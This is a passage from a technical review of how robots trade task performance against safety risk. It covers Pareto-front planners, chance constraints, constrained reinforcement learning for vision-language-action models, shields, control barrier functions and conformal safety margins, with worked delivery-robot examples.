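The simulated results were consistent with the required bounds. Using the cautious strategy on about 83% of runs and the reckless one on the rest would come close to the middle requirement, with a success probability of 0.90 and an average distance of about 46. If the middle strategy worked roughly like that, an operator who asked for a 0.90 probability of success would get a robot that, on about one run in six, took a one-in-three chance of failure.

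The short distances may also be misleading, because the model stops counting distance after a collision, which lowers the average. The same flaw can lead a chance-constrained planner to choose actions because they lead to failure.

### Keeping safety risk separate

*Safe Multi-objective Planning With A Posteriori Preferences* (Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly, 2016) argues that planners shouldn't average safety risk into other objectives, partly because averaging loses information. If each collision counts as 200 minutes, route C scores 10.4. A four-minute route with a 0.032 chance of collision would get the same score but cause 16 times as many collisions.

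Rare events are another reason, because many planners estimate a plan's results by averaging simulated runs, and few of those runs would include a rare failure. Eastwood and colleagues cite a safety standard that covers component failure rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$ per hour. If a planner simulated hourly decisions, such a failure would appear at most once in 100,000 to one billion samples.

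They demonstrated this on a four-by-four grid where a robot had to get past a cliff and sometimes slipped one square towards it. With a slip probability of 0.5, their planner found a safe policy from 100,000 samples. They then lowered the slip probability to one in a million and set the acceptable risk of falling at one in 100 million. The planner had at most about a 10% chance of simulating a slip, and it chose a five-move path along the edge. When they gave it a separate risk model that calculated the chance of falling instead of sampling it, the planner chose a seven-move path one square further from the cliff.

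This is stronger evidence against sampling than against weighted sums. An exact solver would include the slip no matter how rare it was, and with a large enough weight on falling, it would also avoid the edge. The weighted sum would still lose information.

Their planner uses risk both as a limit on the actions it considers and as an objective on the front. To choose a plan from the front, it follows a British safety principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires people to reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The planner starts with the safest plan and moves to the next riskier one only if the safer plan's extra cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

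For the delivery robot, the rule first compares C with B. C takes 107 extra minutes for each collision it avoids relative to B. If the operator considers anything above 110 minutes disproportionate, the robot keeps C. A weighted sum with a weight of 110 would choose A, but the ALARP rule stops before it compares C with A. If the limit is 100 minutes, the robot moves to B and then to A, since B takes 150 extra minutes for each collision it avoids relative to A. The robot never stops at B, because any limit low enough to reject C also rejects B.

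A rule that chooses afterwards therefore still needs an exchange rate. Eastwood and colleagues give £5 million per life saved as a possible limit. But a person looking at the front could pick B for another reason, such as an eight-minute delivery promise. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that their planner can't guarantee finding a safe policy in time, and that building valid risk models remains an open problem.

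### Motion planners that keep several paths

Model checkers of this kind need a finite list of states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Many motion planners therefore use sampling, growing a tree of short movements from the start until some branches reach the goal. An ordinary planner keeps only the best path it has found to each small region, so it can discard the start of the best overall plan.

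Razzaq and colleagues give an example in which every path to the goal goes through a narrow passage and total exposure to a hazardous area must stay below a cap. The shortest path to the passage uses almost all of the allowed exposure, so a planner that keeps only that path can't reach the goal without exceeding the cap. In their tests, the ordinary planner failed to find an acceptable path in most runs. Their version keeps a set of paths to each region, none of which dominates another, so it also keeps a longer path with less exposure.

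*PO-RRT* (2026), a Boston University thesis, applies the same idea to path length and the probability of failure. Suppose one path reaches a point in 20 metres with a 0.01 chance of failure and another takes 25 metres with a 0.002 chance. The planner keeps both, but drops a third path of 26 metres with a 0.01 chance. Like DORA-S, it calculates risk by adding the negative logarithms of the survival probabilities along each path. Once the tree is complete, the user can set limits, group similar paths and choose one. This kind of planner can return route B because it keeps every option that no other option dominates. The thesis tests PO-RRT only in simulation.

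Speed matters more if the robot has to replan as it moves. Ichter, Schmerling and colleagues (2016), in *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs*, used a graphics processor to evaluate more than 100,000 partial plans for a simulated quadrotor in about 100 milliseconds. The planner builds the front from rough estimates of collision probability. It then searches the front for the best-performing plan that meets the cap, and checks candidates with more accurate simulations before returning one.

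### Use on real robots

Bruno Lacerda, Nick Hawes and David Parker have developed planners based on probabilistic model checking for mobile service robots. The office and care-home robots described in the survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues were part of STRANDS, a project that included Hawes and Lacerda. The survey also describes a planner for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks. In a real-world trial, the planner's policies outperformed existing hand-designed ones. Both projects show that such planners can run outside a simulator, but the survey gives no figures on whether they reduced harm.

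Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks*, avoided computing a full policy while the robot runs because they considered it too much computation for their simulated care robot, which works in a home with 30 locations. Their robot finds only two paths, the shortest and the one with the highest estimated chance of success. PRISM then calculates each path's chance of success, and the robot takes the path with the higher one. This is fast, but the robot never accepts a lower chance of success to save distance, so it doesn't offer the operator a trade-off.

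### Limits on computation

Each detail added to a model multiplies the number of states. A floor plan with 10,000 positions, eight headings and 10 battery levels has 800,000 states, and the three-state parcel automaton raises this to 2.4 million. A scheduling benchmark from Forejt and colleagues had slightly more states, and computing its front took 89 minutes on a desktop computer in 2012. Computing time doesn't depend only on size, since another model with about 908,000 states took 13 seconds.

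One way to handle large models is to split them into parts. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) computes upper and lower bounds on each part's Pareto front, and *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) stores such fronts for reuse. For a hospital with 20 identical wards, the front might then need to be computed for only one ward. Each part's front shows the trade-offs between the probabilities of leaving by its different exits, so a part with many exits has many objectives.

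Adding objectives can make the computation much slower. When Forejt and colleagues added a third objective to the model with 908,000 states, the number of points on its front rose from 6 to 57 and the computation time rose from 13 to 142 seconds.

The front can also become very large if the robot is not allowed to choose between plans at random. Suppose a building has 10 junctions, each with a quick passage and a safe one. The quick passages save 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and each second saved adds the same amount of risk. All 1,024 combinations then take different times, and none dominates another. With 20 junctions there are more than a million. If the robot may randomise, the fastest and safest plans are enough, because mixing them gives every trade-off in between. Ichter and colleagues note that searching a known map for efficient paths is NP-hard even with two objectives.

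Planners limit this growth by approximating the front. Razzaq and colleagues drop paths whose objective values are nearly the same as those of a path they have kept, and prove a bound on how much this can worsen the result. A wider tolerance leaves fewer paths to store but a coarser front. Missing a path that is half a second faster would rarely matter for a delivery robot.

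## Learning the trade-off from experience

The planners described so far start from known costs and probabilities. Often nobody has these figures, and the robot has to estimate them from its own trips. This does little damage when the robot is estimating travel time, but it can't estimate rates of harm this way without causing some. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know its collision rates, which are 0.05 on route A and 0.03 on route B. It would need about 1,500 trips on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would have about 120 collisions across both routes during those trips.

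A learning robot also has to decide how often to try options it knows little about instead of the one that looks best so far. With several objectives, which option looks best depends on the user's preferences as well as the robot's estimates.

### Planning with estimated costs

Amorese and colleagues developed a framework for a robot that repeats a task without knowing beforehand what its actions cost. Each round has five steps:

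1. The robot combines its map with an automaton for the task, as a model checker does, and considers only plans that complete the task. The temporal-logic formula is a hard requirement, so no saving in time or energy can make up for breaking it.
2. For each action, the robot holds a probability distribution over what the action costs on average and how much the cost varies. This is a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior guess and narrows as data come in.
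3. It replaces each uncertain cost with an optimistic value and computes the Pareto front for those values.
4. It scores every plan on the front against the outcomes the user prefers, with a bonus for plans that would teach it something, and picks the best.
5. It carries out the plan, records the costs and updates its estimates.

Suppose trips down a corridor vary with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and the robot gives its initial guess of 8 minutes the same weight as one observed trip. After $n$ trips, its estimate of the average has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{n+1}$ minutes. If the robot plans optimistically, using a value two standard deviations below its estimate, it treats an untried corridor as taking 4 minutes and one that has averaged 8 minutes over 15 trips as taking 7. The robot therefore tries unfamiliar corridors early and stops using them once it has enough data to tell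 that they are slow.

Optimism is much less attractive when a bad outcome means harm. If test trips put route A's collision rate between about 0.02 and 0.11, an optimistic planner would use 0.02 and keep sending the robot down A until enough collisions had accumulated to raise that estimate. Given the same data, a robust planner would use 0.11.

### Scoring plans by expected free energy

The fourth step uses active inference, an approach based on a theory of how living systems behave. The user describes the preferred results as a probability distribution, $\hat p(c)$, over a plan's total costs $c$. The robot then picks the plan $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy. A standard form for a robot that is learning unknown cost parameters $\theta$ is

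$$G(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(c\mid\pi)}\big[\ln\hat p(c)\big]\;-\;I(c;\theta\mid\pi).$$

Here $q(c\mid\pi)$ is the robot's prediction of the plan's cost. The expectation is large when the plan will probably produce results the user finds improbable, and therefore unwelcome. The information term $I(c;\theta\mid\pi)$ measures how much the robot expects to learn about $\theta$ by carrying out the plan. This term shrinks as the estimates improve, so the robot gradually stops exploring.

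The same quantity can be written as

$$G(\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(c\mid\pi)\,\|\,\hat p(c)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(c\mid\theta,\pi)\big].$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted results are from the preferred ones. The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the costs would be even if the robot knew $\theta$ exactly.

Amorese and colleagues use a normal distribution for the preference. For a single cost with predicted mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and a preferred mean $m$ with standard deviation $s$, the preference part of the score is

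$$\frac{(\mu-m)^2+v}{2s^2}$$

plus a constant. A plan therefore scores worse if its cost is far from the preferred mean or varies a lot.

This kind of score can select route B, which no weighted sum could. Suppose the operator prefers trips of about 7 minutes with a collision probability of about 0.03, with standard deviations of 1 minute and 0.01. If the robot already knows each route's figures, only their distances from the preferred values matter. A then scores 6.5, B scores 0 and C scores 8.42, so the robot takes B, which has the lowest score.

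The square in the formula also penalises results that are better than the preferred mean. If route C took only 7 minutes, it would be as fast as B and have 28 fewer expected collisions in 1,000 trips. C would still score worse than B (3.92 against 0), because its 0.002 expected collisions per trip are far from the preferred 0.03. For this reason, the framework Amorese and colleagues propose chooses only among plans on the Pareto front. B would not be on the front in this case, because C is as fast and safer, so the robot would take C.

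Restricting the choice to the front doesn't fully remove the problem. If C took 7.1 minutes, B and C would both be on the front, and the robot would take B, accepting the 28 extra collisions to save six seconds a trip. An operator can avoid this by centring the preference on the best value available for each cost, here 4 minutes and 0.002. With the original times and the same standard deviations, B still has the lowest score, at 8.42 against 11.52 for A and 18 for C. If C took 7.1 minutes, it would win with 4.8.

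The standard deviations then largely act as weights. Doubling the standard deviation for time to 2 minutes makes the robot more tolerant of delay, and it switches from B to C in the original example. A user who gives a preferred distribution is therefore still setting an exchange rate, although the rate changes with distance from the preferred values.

The shape of the preference distribution also matters. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) explains that this distribution can be treated as proportional to an exponentiated reward. If that reward is the negative of the sum of time and weighted collision probability, the preference part of the score becomes the weighted sum again, and the robot can't select B. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) notes that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how the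 preferred distribution should be specified. It compares four ways of specifying one, but only in a grid-world navigation task, which is quite different from asking an operator to state one.

### The rover, the random grids and the dishwasher

Amorese and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated Mars rover that had to balance time against radiation. The user's preference was centred near 90 minutes and 6 micrograys, and the simulation ran for 150 rounds. They also benchmarked the framework in 750 randomly generated environments. They report that it outperformed the comparison methods, learned several efficient trade-offs and kept to the user's preference. The user can also change how much the robot favours learning about other trade-offs over following the stated preference.

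Planning can become slow, because the robot computes a new front in every round and the front can be very large.

The dishwashing robot's behavior depends on what goes into the formula and what goes into the costs. "Wash, then dry" is a hard requirement in the formula, so the robot never skips the washing to save time. The danger of dropping a fragile jar is only a cost, scored by the jar's height. Height is a sensible stand-in because a jar that falls further is more likely to break, but the score isn't a probability of breakage and has no upper limit. If a user strongly prefers speed, the robot will lift jars high.

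The framework also assumes that every movement ends where the robot intended and that only the costs are random. This assumption makes the guarantee on the task possible, because a plan then either satisfies the formula or doesn't. But the guarantee doesn't cover a wheel that slips into a forbidden area or a gripper that loses the jar. In the delivery example, a trip on route A ends either at the customer or in a collision. A model with deterministic movement can't represent both endings, so it could only count the collision as a random cost on a trip that always arrives.

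Amorese and colleagues argue that the framework makes a robot's behaviour more transparent. This is plausible, since a user could see from the front which plans the robot didn't choose. But their main experiments don't test this claim with people, and the group doesn't seem to have published a follow-up that does.

### Training a policy under a cap

A robot that acts on camera images has far too many possible states to list, so it usually relies on a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a budget to that training. It uses the same problem as a constrained MDP, but estimates both the reward and the harm by trial and error. If $J_r$ is the policy's average reward, $J_c$ its average safety cost and $b$ the budget, the training problem is

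$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ J_r(\theta)-\lambda\big(J_c(\theta)-b\big),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the network's parameters.

Training alternates between two updates. The algorithm first holds the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed, runs the current policy, and adjusts the network to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It then raises the multiplier if the measured cost is above the budget and lowers it if the cost is below, much as the warehouse robot in the study by Arief and colleagues did after each trip. The policy here is a network that changes only a little at each update, so it responds slowly to a new multiplier. The multiplier may rise too far before the policy responds, and the policy and multiplier can then swing back and forth.

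The multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded its budget. A policy that starts out unsafe therefore has to cause harm, real or simulated, before training makes it safer. This is the main reason researchers train such policies in simulation, where failures do no real damage, although the simulator may be wrong.

The constraint also applies to the average number of violations per run. If the limit is one, a policy that causes one violation on every run meets it, and so does a policy that causes 100 violations on one run in 100 and none on the others.

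### A satellite inspector with a risk budget

Carer and Abdin (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated spacecraft to photograph a navigation satellite. The policy repeatedly chooses its next camera position from 100 points on a sphere of radius 50 metres around the satellite. The spacecraft must stay outside a keep-out sphere of radius 30 metres, but errors in navigation and thrust can push it inside. The policy earns a reward for photographing new surface, minus a small penalty for each transfer between positions. The cost is 1 for a transfer whose actual path enters the keep-out sphere and 0 otherwise.

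In this problem, the software calculates which positions the spacecraft can reach and removes the others from the policy's options, so the policy doesn't need to learn the limits on fuel and reach. The multiplier handles only the random part, the risk of entering the keep-out sphere.

To reduce the swings, Carer and Abdin control the multiplier with a rule borrowed from industrial control. If the measured breach rate exceeds the budget by $e_k$ at update $k$, the new multiplier is

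$$\lambda_k=\max(0,\;K_P e_k+I_k+K_D D_k).$$

$I_k$ is a running total of past excesses and shortfalls, scaled and kept within limits. $D_k$ is the latest increase in the excess, or zero if the excess fell. The constants $K_P$ and $K_D$ set how strongly the multiplier responds to the current excess and to its latest increase.

In one reported training run with a breach-rate budget of 0.02, the untrained policy entered the keep-out sphere on about one transfer in three. The multiplier rose to about 0.45, then settled near 0.38, and the breach rate fell below the budget after about 100,000 of the 300,000 training steps. The policy must therefore have made more than 2,000 simulated breaches before it met the budget, and probably several times that.

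All the trained policies kept within their budgets when Carer and Abdin tested them over 1,000 inspections per training run:

| Budget, share of transfers | Actual share | Transfers per inspection | Expected breaches per inspection | Fuel, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.52% | 23.2 | 0.12 | 10.6 |
| 2% | 0.47% | 24.7 | 0.12 | 11.5 |
| 5% | 1.90% | 27.7 | 0.53 | 13.0 |
| 10% | 3.30% | 32.1 | 1.1 | 15.2 |
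| 20% | 13.28% | 32.1 | 4.3 | 15.4 |

The expected breaches are approximate, since they come from multiplying the average share by the average number of transfers. They matter because the budget limits the share of transfers that breach the sphere and not the risk of an inspection. If breaches are independent, the policy with the 1% budget has about an 11% chance of at least one breach per inspection. A mission planner who read "1%" as the risk of the whole inspection would be wrong by a factor of 11. (A breach is not a collision, since the satellite is only 13 metres across.)

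Tightening the budget did not visibly reduce performance in this test. All five policies photographed about 98% to 99% of the surface that could be seen, and the strictest used the least fuel. Carer and Abdin conclude that the strictest budget needs no extra fuel or manoeuvres in this geometry. But any policy that meets a 1% budget also meets a 20% budget, so the best policy under the looser budget must be at least as good as the best under the stricter one. The policy trained with a 20% budget made nine more transfers without covering more of the surface. Training must have missed better policies at the looser budgets, so the comparison is a poor measure of how much performance is lost to safety. The task is also easy, because ten well-chosen positions are enough to photograph nearly everything.

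The learned policy was safer than the usual engineering method, a simple planner that adds a fixed margin to the keep-out sphere. With a 5-metre margin, the planner breached the sphere on 1.14% of transfers, compared with 0.47% for the policy with the 2% budget. The planner needed fewer transfers, so the gap per inspection was smaller, at about 0.22 expected breaches for the planner and 0.12 for the policy. The planner also used 20% less fuel. Carer and Abdin tested only one margin, and a wider one might have closed the safety gap.

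### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "find a bed", and outputs a robot's movements. Developers first train most of these models to imitate demonstrations and can then improve them by reinforcement learning, usually with a reward only for finishing the task.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added a safety budget to that second stage. The robot works in simulated homes with deliberate hazards: narrow corners, obstacles that have left the camera's view, crowded fragile objects, items balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation counts as 1 against the budget, so knocking over a vase counts as much as touching the stove. The budget was 20% of the average violation count for the same kind of model trained for the task alone.

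The table gives each method's success rate, followed by its average number of violations per run.

| Task | Trained for the task only | Fixed penalty | Safety budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Constrained training cut total violations across the three tasks by 84% compared with training for the task alone, and success rose slightly. Safety and performance needn't conflict when unsafe behaviour, such as repeatedly driving into a corner, also makes the robot fail. The difference in violations was largest on tasks the robot couldn't complete, where the model trained only for the task averaged about 72 per run and the constrained model averaged 2.2.

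A robot trained under a budget can learn to avoid only the dangers it meets in training, so those hazards mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the same method in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, violations on the search task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

The level of the budget is harder to defend, because a fifth of the careless baseline robot's violations is still about eight per run on the hardest task. It is also unclear whether the robot met this budget, since the paper gives its average as 8.08 violations per run in one table and 8.98 in another. If the budget was a fifth of the baseline's test result, it was 8.67, and only the lower average meets it. The 84% figure matches that lower average. The paper also describes a physical robot that avoided obstacles while picking up objects, but gives no violation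 rate for it.

These success rates include runs with violations. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) retested the method and counted a run as successful only if it had no violations. By that standard, success was 59% on the search task and 34% on the combined task. The average costs in the two papers are almost the same, so the robots probably behaved similarly in both. In that case, about a third of the apparent successes on the search task, and nearly half on the combined task, included at least one violation, which could not be seen from the average cost.

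Tayal and Nambi's own method tries to avoid a constant trade between reward and cost. It trains a second network to estimate a safety value,

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t),$$

where $\ell(s_t)$ is the safety margin at time $t$, positive if the robot is safe and negative if it isn't, and $\gamma<1$ gives later moments less weight. If $V(s)$ is negative, the robot will eventually break the constraint whatever it does. During training, the policy learns only from the task reward where the second network judges its action safe, and only to increase the safety value elsewhere.

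Across five simulated tasks, the method's rate of violation-free success averaged 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. Tayal and Nambi report an average fall in cost of 57%, but their results table gives 47% if each task counts equally. Separating task learning from safety learning seems to help, because success on one task was 54% with the separation and 33% when the same safety network was used as an ordinary penalty. Even so, the method completed only 32% to 68% of runs without a violation, depending on the task.

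A person still sets the trade-off in this method by choosing a cost budget and a threshold for "safe". Another AI model provides the safety margin by rating each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. On two of the tasks, the method combines these ratings using hand-set weights of 5, 4, 5, 2 and 3.

*SafeDojo* (2026) runs the trial and error in a learned video model that predicts what the robot's camera would show after each action, so the robot can learn from predicted collisions. The model still has to learn what a collision looks like, so the study trained it on 1,500 simulated runs for each group of four tasks. Half of these runs included collisions.

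When obstacles were near the target, the robot completed the task without a collision in 53.25% of runs, compared with 45% for SafeVLA. When the obstacles were placed along the robot's path instead, both methods did so in about 50% of runs. The gain in the first case came from completing more tasks, since about 17% of successful runs included a collision under each method. On a physical robot arm, 70% of runs across five tasks succeeded without a collision, although there were few trials.

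The multiplier in SafeDojo adjusts itself, but its starting value still had a large effect because training stopped after at most 100 updates. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. The designers therefore still had to choose a weight. The predicted collision cost ended at 0.101, well under the budget of 0.2, but *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this doesn't show that the deployed robot meets the original constraint.

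*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark with 13 categories of hazard, also reports that runs that complete the task unsafely remain common. *VLSA* (2025) argues that retraining is expensive and usually makes safety a soft objective, and proposes enforcing constraints while the robot runs instead. The results so far support that argument, since constrained training has made these models much safer on average, but none of the tested versions comes close to a low probability of violating a constraint on each run.

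### Policies that take the weighting as an input

A policy trained under one budget or weight keeps that trade-off after deployment, so changing it normally means retraining. A preference-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the weights as an input. During training, the algorithm gives the policy many weightings and rewards it according to each. The operator can then choose a weighting when the robot is in use. For the delivery robot, the same policy would take route A if the operator counted a collision as 100 minutes and route C if the operator counted it as 200.

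Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, trained a policy of this kind for a four-legged robot. The operator divides a total weight of 1 among following commands, keeping the body stable and saving energy. The reward at each moment is

$$u_t=w_{\text{track}}r_t^{\text{track}}+w_{\text{stab}}r_t^{\text{stab}}+w_{\text{eff}}r_t^{\text{eff}}+r_t^{\text{prior}}.$$

The last term covers things like posture and footstep timing, which the robot needs to walk at all. The operator can't change this term's weight. In difficult simulated conditions, the robot fell in 6% of tests with this design and in up to 21.8% with the alternatives, some of which let the operator adjust more or handled the walking terms differently.

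Mousa and colleagues then tried 100 weightings in simulation. The average correlation between the weight on an objective and the result on it was 0.843, so raising a weight usually improved the result on that objective. But 33 of the 100 weightings produced dominated behaviour, meaning that another weighting did at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.

The same policy worked on a physical Unitree Go2 robot without further training. Changing only the weights reduced energy use by up to 30.4%, position error by up to 38.7% and maximum body tilt by up to 59.0%, compared with equal priorities. Each reduction is the best result for that objective, and each came from a different weighting, so the robot didn't achieve all three at once. Each setting had five trials.

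The weights have the same limits as any weighted sum. A policy trained this way may not find a compromise like route B, and the operator can't tell from a weight of 0.5 on stability how likely the robot is to fall. Mousa and colleagues kept each weighting fixed for a whole run, so their tests don't show what happens if someone changes it while the robot is moving.

*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that accepts the user's preference in numbers or in words, such as "run economically". Its initial training uses recorded runs from six simulated environments, so it needs no new trial and error at that stage. The written preferences in the training data came from fixed templates that turned numerical weights into phrases. An operator's own wording may be less consistent, and a phrase like "run aggressively"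 doesn't state how much extra risk the operator would accept.

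## Safeguards that act while the robot runs

Even a policy trained under a safety budget can propose a dangerous action. A safety filter checks each proposed action while the robot runs and changes or blocks unsafe ones. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a typical filter into a monitor that scores how safe an action is, a fallback policy, and a rule for when and how the fallback takes over.

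This split lets the policy be as complex as the task needs. Engineers can prove very little about a neural network with billions of parameters, but they don't have to if the filter keeps the robot safe whatever the network proposes. The filter can be small enough to check thoroughly, and developers can retrain the policy without repeating that check. The safety guarantee still depends on the filter's model of the robot and its surroundings.

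### Shields computed from a model

A shield is a filter that software computes from an MDP. The software first finds $H_{\min}(s)$, the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state $s$. A classical shield then allows action $a$ only if it keeps that minimum:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,H_{\min}(s')=H_{\min}(s).$$

The shield replaces any disallowed action with an allowed one. If some policy has no risk, the shield blocks every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely that harm is. It would keep the delivery robot in its depot, as a strict ranking would.

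*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that allow some risk. Checking each action separately against a risk limit doesn't keep the total risk within that limit. Suppose the chance of collision over a whole trip may be at most 0.03, and the trip passes two junctions, each with a shortcut that has a 0.02 chance of collision. Either shortcut alone is within the limit, but taking both gives a 0.0396 chance of collision. The shield therefore has to record that the robot took the first shortcut so that it can block the second.

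Even a shield with memory can't always enforce a risk limit exactly. Suppose roadworks send the robot left on half of its trips and right on the other half, and each street has a shortcut with a 0.06 chance of collision. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one street has an overall risk of 0.03, and one that takes it on both has a risk of 0.06. Suppose also that the limit is between these two values. When the robot is on the left street, the shield can't observe what the policy would have done on the right, so it must either block some policies that meet the limit or allow some that don't. Heck and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can avoid this problem in every MDP.

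The remedy starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through choices the policy has made before. It adds a choice to the shield if even the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit still meets the limit. The order matters because adding one choice can leave too little of the permitted risk for a more useful one later.

In a simulated drone delivery, an agent that ignored safety crashed with probability 0.24. With a crash-probability limit of 0.2, a classical shield prevented all crashes but allowed only 21% of actions. The new shield allowed 66%, with a crash probability of 0.2. An older shield that evaluated each step separately allowed every action, so the crash probability stayed at 0.24. The share of allowed actions is a rough guide to task performance, since a single blocked action can prevent a delivery.

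Shields also need outcome probabilities, which a robot may have to learn. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can start strict and loosen as the estimates improve. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sets of possible probabilities, so its guarantee holds with high confidence even during learning.

### Control barrier functions

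For positions and speeds that vary continuously, a filter can use a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive when the robot's state $x$ is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. If the robot moves according to $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command, the filter requires

$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big[f(x)+g(x)u\big]\ge-\gamma\,h(x).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly $h$ may fall, and some versions use another increasing function in place of $\gamma h$. The robot may approach danger quickly from far away, more slowly when near, and not at all at the boundary. If it starts in a safe state and always meets the condition, it stays safe.

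The filter changes the proposed command $u_0$ as little as possible:

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\|u-u_0\|^2\quad\text{subject to the condition above.}$$

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at 1.5 m/s and must stay at least 0.25 metres away from it. If $d$ is the distance to the wall, then $h=d-0.25$. If the command sets the speed $v$ directly, the condition becomes $v\le\gamma(d-0.25)$. With $\gamma=1$ per second, the filter begins to slow the robot at 1.75 metres. It allows 1 m/s at 1.25 metres and 0.5 m/s at 0.75 metres.

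A larger $\gamma$ saves time by delaying the slowdown, but the brakes may not keep up. With $\gamma=3$, the filter first acts at 0.75 metres. If the robot takes 0.15 seconds to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s², it needs $0.15\times1.5+1.5^2/5=0.675$ metres to stop. It would come to rest 7.5 cm from the wall, well inside the margin. The calculation of $h$ assumed that the robot could change speed instantly. A better barrier function for this robot also subtracts the stopping distance:

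$$h=d-0.25-0.15v-v^2/5.$$

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter simulates what would happen after the proposed action. One version is model predictive shielding, which *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes as switching to a backup policy when the filter can't certify that the robot could recover from an action. A simple form works like this:

1. Simulate the proposed action for one time step, followed by a fallback such as full braking.
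2. If the whole trajectory is safe and ends in a state where the robot can remain safely, carry out the action and store the fallback.
3. Otherwise, carry out the fallback stored at the previous step.

If the robot starts with a safe fallback and the model is accurate, the robot always has a safe fallback. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the robot in the wall example travels 0.15 metres during the proposed step and then needs 0.675 metres to stop. The predictive filter therefore lets it continue at full speed until it is 1.075 metres from the wall, whereas the barrier filter with $\gamma=1$ began slowing it at 1.75 metres. The predictive filter saves time here, but the robot brakes harder.

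Other predictive filters search for a new trajectory. *Shield-Loco* (2026) replans a legged robot's footsteps, but only when it predicts a violation. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) covers policies that propose several options, such as passing a person on the left or the right. Its filter looks for the safe trajectory closest to the policy's whole distribution of options, because averaging the two would send the robot into the person. The paper also derives a bound on the reward lost to filtering.

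*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) applies predictive filters to a real machine that strayed up to 1.91 metres from its path under a learned policy. The filters guarantee that the constraints hold over the prediction horizon. The state at the end of the horizon also matters, because a trajectory that is safe for two seconds could still end at full speed just short of a wall.

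### Setting margins from data

To allow for errors in the robot's movements, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, require the barrier condition to hold with a stated probability. For a robot that acts in discrete steps, the condition is

$$P\big(h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)\big)\ge1-\delta,$$

where $\gamma$ is now the fraction of the clearance that the robot may use in one step and $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability.

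At 1.75 metres from the wall, with steps of 0.1 seconds and $\gamma=0.1$, the same robot may drive at up to 1.5 m/s if there is no error. If its position after each step has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, it must move 1.6 cm less per step to meet the condition with probability 0.95, which lowers the limit to 1.34 m/s. For a probability of 0.999, the limit is 1.19 m/s, and if the standard deviation is also doubled, it is 0.88 m/s.

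Actual errors may not follow a normal distribution. Conformal prediction avoids that assumption by taking the margin from recorded errors. With $N$ errors sorted from smallest to largest, the margin is the one at position

$$r=\lceil(N+1)(1-\delta)\rceil.$$

For 99 recorded errors and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The next error will be within the margin with probability at least 0.95, provided it arises under the same conditions as the recorded ones. Strictly, the errors must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A robot that moves from carpet to a wet floor breaks this assumption.

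Adaptive conformal prediction responds by updating the allowed failure probability after each step:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\delta_k+\eta(\delta-e_k).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size, and $e_k$ is 1 if the latest error fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\delta_k$, which widens the next margin. The guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate, so the misses could all happen in tight spaces such as doorways.

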